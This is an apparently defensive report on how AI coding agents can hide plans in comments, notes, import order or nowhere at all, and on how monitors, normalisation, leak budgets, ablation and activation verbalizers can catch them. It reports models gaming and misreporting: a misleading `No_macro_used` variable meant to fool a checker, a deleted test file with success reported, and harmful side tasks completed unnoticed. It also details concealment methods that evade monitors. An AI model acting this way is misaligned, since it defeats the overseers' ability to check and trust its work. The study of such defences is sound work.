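None of these studies tested monitors on every form of hidden content in code. But their results can be applied to the billing agent, which might conceal the refund error in four ways.

| Where the plan is | CoT-only | Action-only | Full-transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment in plain English (displaced) | Does not see it | Sees and can understand it | Sees and can understand it |
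| Private shorthand in a comment (encoded) | Does not see it | Sees it, may not understand it | Sees it, and the chain of thought may help to explain it |
| The order of two import lines (encoded and disguised) | Does not see it | Sees the lines but not the message | Sees the lines but not the message |
| Nowhere, because the agent never wrote it | Nothing to see | Sees only the resulting actions | Sees only the resulting actions |

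Displaced reasoning is the easiest case as long as the monitor receives the code, because a comment that tells the agent to leave refunds wrong is as incriminating as the same sentence in a chain of thought. The monitor may still not raise an alert. GPT-6.2 Astra could read the agent's reasoning and still missed half of the violations, and a comment could mislead a monitor in the same way by giving a respectable excuse for the change below it. A comment such as "Refunds follow the old contract, leave as is" would be more dangerous than an open admission.

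When an agent encodes its reasoning, a full-transcript monitor has an advantage over an action-only one. If the agent calls untested code "grey", it may also use the word in its chain of thought, where the surrounding sentences could make the meaning clear. The advantage disappears if the agent uses its shorthand only in comments. A message encoded in the order of the import lines is harder for every monitor to detect, since nothing indicates that it exists.

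A more capable monitor might learn to read an encoded message, but if the agent wrote nothing, as in the last row of the table, even the best monitor can only infer the plan from the agent's actions.

Guan and colleagues point out in their 2026 post that missing steps are often harmless. An agent that multiplies two long numbers need not write that 2 × 2 = 4, because a monitor can fill in that step and still follow the calculation. But a monitor can't infer the decision to keep quiet about refunds from general knowledge. It sees that the agent repaired one function and didn't mention another, which is also what it would see if an honest agent had never opened the refund code. The one useful clue might be in the tool calls, if they show that the agent opened the refund code and read the faulty line.

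Questioning the agent after it has finished can provide more evidence. Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", with the earlier work still in context. Monitors did better when they could read the model's chain of thought as it responded, and improved less when they could read only its answer. The models evidently revealed less in their answers than in their reasoning. However, the experiment used OpenAI models up to GPT-5 Thinking, and a model with Astra's control over its chain of thought might reveal less.

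Outside the large developers, a monitor designed to read both reasoning and actions may receive only the actions. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, OpenAI's interface omitted up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it should have provided. A customer whose monitor relied on those summaries would have been monitoring only actions for most of the session, perhaps without knowing it.

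## Finding and removing hidden content in code

If a monitor receives only part of an agent's record, the developer can expose plans written in plain English by sending it the rest. When a plan looks like ordinary code, the overseer has to rewrite the code, test whether the agent needed it, or look inside the model.

### Reading the whole record

Collecting everything takes some care, because a coding agent can delete its own files and tidy its own history. A thorough harness would do four things:

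1. Save every tool call in full, including the contents of files and the instructions to subagents.
2. Copy the working directory after each call, so that a scratch file survives even if the agent deletes it before committing.
3. Give the monitor the raw text of comments and messages, not the page that a browser displays, along with every commit from before a squash.
4. List the text that the agent wrote and later removed.

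Even a monitor that reads an agent's thinking as well as its actions misses some misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reports results with such a monitor on SHADE-Arena, a test that gives an agent a long ordinary task and a harmful side task and tells it to complete both without looking suspicious. Mythos Preview completed the side task unnoticed in about 4% to 5% of runs, compared with 0% to 3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Its advantage came from long runs, where it kept the side task out of its thinking. The monitor also flagged about 2% of honest runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its thinking and at completing such side tasks undetected.

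A full record is also long. Comments alone can make up most of it, as Qwen's did in one contest solution. When Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 of Mythos Preview's test transcripts for deliberate underperformance, it had to cut the longest into pieces. This can separate a plan from the action that carries it out, and the grader mistook at least one piece for an unfinished submission. A researcher reviewed the twenty transcripts or pieces with the most suspicious scores and found behaviour related to deliberate underperformance in one. Some of the others contained different misbehaviour, such as tampering with the scoring.

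More text also means more harmless passages that look suspicious. For example, programmers call a quick repair a "hack", and rough notes contain ideas that the agent later drops. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest completions would raise at least 100 false alarms for each real case.

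Comments can also persuade a reviewer that bad code is harmless, which is why Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025) stripped them from the code before one of its monitors read it. To get the benefits of both removing and keeping comments, a developer can run one monitor on the stripped code and another on the full record. If the agent has written "Refunds follow the old contract, leave as is" above the faulty refund function, the first monitor receives only the function, which charges for 31 days in every month. To limit false alarms, the developer can set the two monitors' thresholds jointly, as Anthropic did, so that together they flag 1% of honest solutions.

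### Rewriting code into a standard form

Reading more text doesn't help if the message is in the order of two import lines. Normalisation removes such a message without anyone having to find it. It rewrites code into a standard form, so that choices which make no difference to the program can't carry information. The billing function might become this:

```python
def monthly_charge(v1, v2, v3):
    v4 = calendar.monthrange(v2, v3)[1]
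    return v1 * v4
```

The normalised function does the same calculation as before. Its name has to stay because other files call the function. Normalisation removed the comment about leap years and the name `days_in_month`, which showed colleagues what the second line was for. Each kind of normalisation makes code harder to read in a different way.

| Step | Hidden content it destroys | What people lose |
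|---|---|---|
| Delete invisible characters | Anything spelled out in them | Little, though emoji and some scripts need a few |
| Strip comments | Plain plans, private shorthand and messages in the wording | The reasons for the code |
| Reformat and sort imports | Messages in spacing, quotation marks and import order | Deliberate layout, such as aligned tables |
| Rename identifiers | Messages in the choice of names | The clearest clues to what values mean |
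| Paraphrase comments and notes | Messages in word choice, but not the plain meaning | Exact wording and sometimes a technical detail |
| Have another model refactor the code | Most messages in names, statement order and equivalent expressions | Familiar code, and some confidence that it still works |

The normalised version has to reach whoever would read the hidden message. If only the monitor gets it, the agent can still read its original names and comments, and the monitor loses evidence. Within a session, the original text stays in the agent's context window even after the file on disk changes. Normalisation therefore works best between sessions, or when one agent hands work to another. The developer can keep the original for people and give later agents the rewritten copy. Those agents may do worse, though, because models rely on descriptive names to understand code.

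### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

Because rewriting uses resources, a developer might want to rewrite only suspicious text. Dimgba and Williams tested how much protection this gives. They took 104 model replies and made three altered versions of each, with a message hidden in the choice of tokens, in synonyms or in invisible characters. A small model paraphrased the text, and a program deleted the invisible characters. The researchers compared rewriting every reply with rewriting only those that a detector flagged. They set a loose detector to strike the best balance between catches and errors, and a strict one to flag only 1% of clean replies.

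| Out of 104 | Rewrite everything | Loose detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages destroyed | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean replies altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The paraphrasing method was the same throughout, but with the strict detector it destroyed one synonym message instead of 103, because the detector let the others pass unchanged. The synonym messages were only one to four bits long, so they probably changed the text too little to be detected. This is discouraging for code, where short signals are also the easiest to hide.

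In a further test on 48 replies, a simulated sender changed its hiding method whenever a message failed. In the final round it got 19 bits through, compared with 10 for a sender that never changed. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, every message that got through intact used synonyms, the method the detector was worst at spotting.

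The results favour rewriting everything, at least at points where a hidden message could do serious harm. Choi and colleagues' watermark tests suggest this would also work on code, since hardly any of their hidden identifiers survived refactoring by a capable model. But Dimgba and Williams measured whether the rewritten replies kept their meaning, and they warn that such a measure can't verify executable code. A developer would have to run the project's tests after every rewrite and accept that the tests might miss a new bug. The developer would also have to check the second model's work as well as the first's.

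### A budget for leaked bits

No rewriting step catches everything, so an overseer may also want to limit how fast information can leak. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a checkpoint that every outgoing message must pass. The attacker doesn't control the checkpoint, even if the agent is following the attacker's instructions.

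The checkpoint first normalises the message by deleting invisible characters, replacing non-Latin letters that look like Latin ones, and putting the fields of structured data in a fixed order. Later stages can standardise spacing and punctuation and replace synonyms with one standard word. Another stage estimates how many hidden bits the message could hold and subtracts that number from the destination's budget, which refills at a fixed rate. When the budget runs out, the checkpoint delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

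Suppose a company allows 60 bits an hour and lets the unused budget build up to 600 bits. An agent sends a 100-character string in base64, a format that represents arbitrary data with 64 ordinary characters. Each character can carry six bits, so the string uses up the full 600, and another string of that length would have to wait ten hours. Because the system deliberately overestimates, a harmless attachment of the same length and format would use just as much of the budget.

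Metere measured leakage as the mutual information between each bit *X* that the sender hid and the bit *Y* that the receiver read:

I(X;Y) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

For random bits, measured leakage is one when the receiver always reads them correctly and zero when the reading is unrelated to what the sender hid. By default, the checkpoint enforces only the steps that are unlikely to damage honest messages. Under this default, messages hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 got through in full, although the system logged every one. When the checkpoint enforced all steps, measured leakage fell to zero on every text channel.

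That zero applies to the encoders Metere built for the test, with 20 trials each, and someone else's encoder might do better. The strictest settings also delay messages, because the system releases them at a fixed pace to stop an agent from signalling through their timing.

The design would need changes to suit a coding agent. It inspects messages, not the files an agent leaves for its next session, and evening out spaces would break a Python program because indentation is part of the syntax. The budget is better at stopping an agent from sending a stolen password than from sending a short reminder, because a few bits can select a plan agreed in advance. Metere acknowledges that an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

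### Deleting text to see whether the agent needed it

Normalisation can remove a message without revealing whether there was one. Ablation, which means removing part of a system to find out what it did, can provide evidence. Suppose that a reviewer is suspicious of an odd passage in the billing agent's `notes.md`. A test could go as follows:

1. Save the project after the session that produced the note.
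2. Make four versions of it. One keeps the passage, one deletes it and one rewords it with the same meaning. The control version keeps it but deletes a harmless passage of the same length, to show how much any deletion disturbs the agent.
3. Treat other copies of the passage in the same way, including those in old commits and summaries.
4. Start new sessions from each version, many times over, and record whether the agent repairs the bug and what it tells the user.

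The test is easiest between sessions because, during a session, some of the newest Claude models reject their earlier thinking if the customer's software has altered a message preceding that thinking. Here are some invented results, with 100 runs of each version.

| Version | Bug repaired | Report mentions refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Passage kept | 80 | 5 |
| Passage deleted | 50 | 60 |
| Passage reworded | 79 | 6 |
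| Control | 78 | 5 |

The agent makes 30 fewer repairs when the passage is deleted, and the control rules out a general effect of deleting text, so those repairs depended on the passage. The passage also made the agent less likely to mention refunds, which a test that recorded only repairs would have missed.

With 100 runs each, the standard error of the difference in repair rates is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100), or about 6 percentage points. A gap of 30 points is nearly five times that. With ten runs each, the standard error would be about 20 points, and the same gap could easily arise by chance. A convincing test can therefore require hundreds of agent sessions for a single passage.

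The drop doesn't show that the passage hid anything, because agents also rely on honest notes. Developers ask agents to keep progress logs so that later sessions do better, and the comments that Pan, Sun and colleagues gave to small models still helped after being completely reworded. In the invented results, rewording made almost no difference, so the agent was using the plain meaning, which a monitor could also read.

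If the reworded version had also fallen to 50 repairs, the exact wording would have mattered, perhaps because it contained a private code or because the paraphrase lost a file name or a number. The experimenter could check for lost details and then measure the steganographic gap between the agent and a comparable model.

An unchanged score is also hard to interpret, because the agent might have worked the plan out again from the code or found a copy that the experimenter missed. Ablation is easiest to interpret when a particular action depends on a particular text, as in the GitHub replay, where the injected actions stopped once the researchers removed the HTML comments.

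In a related test, Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview hid information in its chain of thought through details such as the choice between bullets and numbers. It trained two copies of the base model on 9,000 solutions to mathematics problems. One copy learned from the original thinking, and the other from a different model's paraphrase of it. If the original wording had carried useful hidden information, the first copy should have scored higher, but the two scored about the same.

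That is good evidence against encoded reasoning in Mythos Preview's mathematics. But the solutions contained no tool calls, so the test didn't cover code comments or tool arguments. It also required so many resources that Anthropic used thinking from an earlier stage of training instead of repeating the work on the final model.

### Turning activations into words

All these methods depend on text that the agent wrote. If the agent never wrote down its reasons, an overseer can look at its activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates them into English. It works with copies of the model under study:

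1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one token.
2. A copy called the verbalizer receives *h* and writes a short explanation of it.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces its best guess at the activation, *ĥ*.
4. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small.

The explanation must contain information about the activation for the reconstructor to recover it. The reconstruction score is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. The researchers' tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The reward does not require the explanation to be true or even readable. The explanations are in English largely because the verbalizer is first trained on ordinary summaries.

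Since the two copies train together, they could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse. It got much worse when they cut the explanations to two or three sentences, but that removes real information, so it doesn't point to a code. Similarly, a drop in an agent's performance after its notes are summarised is weaker evidence of a code than a drop after they are carefully paraphrased.

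### The `No_macro_used` case

Anthropic used the verbalizer on Mythos Preview's training sessions and found a case where the model had put a misleading variable in its code. The task prohibited macros, Python and scripts, but the model wrote a script that used macros. At the top, it set a variable called `No_macro_used` to `True`, which the script never used.

The verbalizer's explanations mentioned grading and misleading a checker, although the model's visible reasoning mentioned neither. For the tokens of that line, one explanation described a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and another described a marker meant to signal compliance to potential checkers. Other explanations referred to what a grader would probably inspect, and one near the end of the session described the solution as a potential loophole.

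The variable's name was apparently a message to a program or person checking the work. It wasn't a reasoning channel, because the variable held no intermediate result and the model had no need to read it later. The name was in plain English, and a monitor that compared it with the script could have caught the false statement without seeing any activations. Renaming the variable to `v1` would have removed the statement. The activations added evidence about why the model wrote it.

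Anthropic describes a second case in which the visible reasoning gave an excuse. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's explanations described worry about a penalty for deleting tests, and they referred to a grader for about 10% of tokens.

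Anthropic compared this with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate concepts. The autoencoder gave independent evidence that the model represented its action as breaking a rule, but none that it was thinking about a grader. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder hadn't learned that concept. Anthropic calls such hidden reasoning about graders rare and did not test whether it affected the model's actions in either case.

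### How far to trust the explanations

The verbalizer can confabulate, meaning it can produce fluent but false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four verbalizers Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the verbalizers' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. For a sentence about a singer's real name, one verbalizer invented three other names.

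The explanations were still informative enough that a judge who saw only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues measured the error rate by checking claims against the text, so a correct description of a thought that the model never wrote down would also count as unsupported.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a narrower test that shows why this matters for judging intent. The test used the reconstructor to score the verbalizer's account of an activation against rival accounts. The correct account beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that second result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The study covered one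 verbalizer and only claims that could be checked against the conversation.

The statements "the model added this variable to fool a checker" and "the model added this variable to label its settings" differ in only one claim. Nobody has tested whether the tool's weakness extends to claims about a model's own purposes. If it does, the tool could show that the model was thinking about checkers without showing what it intended to do about them.

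The verbalizer may also be inferring the motive from the surrounding text. Anyone who read an instruction to avoid macros, a script full of macros and a variable called `No_macro_used` would suspect a trick. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether such descriptions reflect the target model or the verbalizer's own knowledge.

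Some evidence suggests that a verbalizer's answers can reflect the model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a word, processed the same text, and the verbalizer gave three different answers, which the text alone can't explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the secret word from most such models by describing how their activations differed from the original model's.

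A stronger check is to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the verbalizer's explanation to say that even numbers brought a penalty, then converted that edit into a change in the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Nobody has reported a test like this for `No_macro_used`.

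For now, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends that users of the tool look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, distrust single details, and confirm anything important by another method. It reports that an automated auditor found a model's deliberately implanted motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

Running the verbalizer on every token would take too much compute. It writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so at 300 per activation, a 20,000-token session would produce six million tokens of explanation. Anthropic has screened large numbers of training sessions using signals from its sparse autoencoder, which take less compute, and an overseer could run the verbalizer only on the few sessions that stand out. Customers of a closed model can't use either method because they don't have access to its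 activations.

### Matching the defence to the hiding place

The four defences differ most in how they handle plain meaning.

| Defence | Displaced reasoning | Encoded reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole record | Works well, unless a comment misleads the monitor | Shows odd shorthand, but not a message in ordinary-looking code |
| Normalisation | Works if it deletes the text, fails if it only paraphrases | Works well if applied to everything, without finding the message |
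| Ablation | Shows whether the agent used the text | Can show that the wording mattered, without decoding it |
| Reading activations | Can suggest a motive that the text leaves out | Might suggest what the agent meant, but nobody has shown this for code |

Paraphrasing can disrupt coded messages, but it doesn't remove instructions written in plain language. If the billing agent writes "Leave refunds wrong and don't mention it" for a later session, a good paraphrase keeps the instruction, so a monitor has to read the note and block it. If the agent instead writes "t2 grey, rf grey, hold", a paraphraser that can't decode the message may garble it or copy the unfamiliar words unchanged. Deleting the line is safer, and an ablation test can then show whether later sessions relied on it.

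A tool that sorts imports takes a fraction of a second to remove a signal hidden in the order of two import lines. That signal is too small for any monitor to detect and too minor to justify hundreds of test runs.
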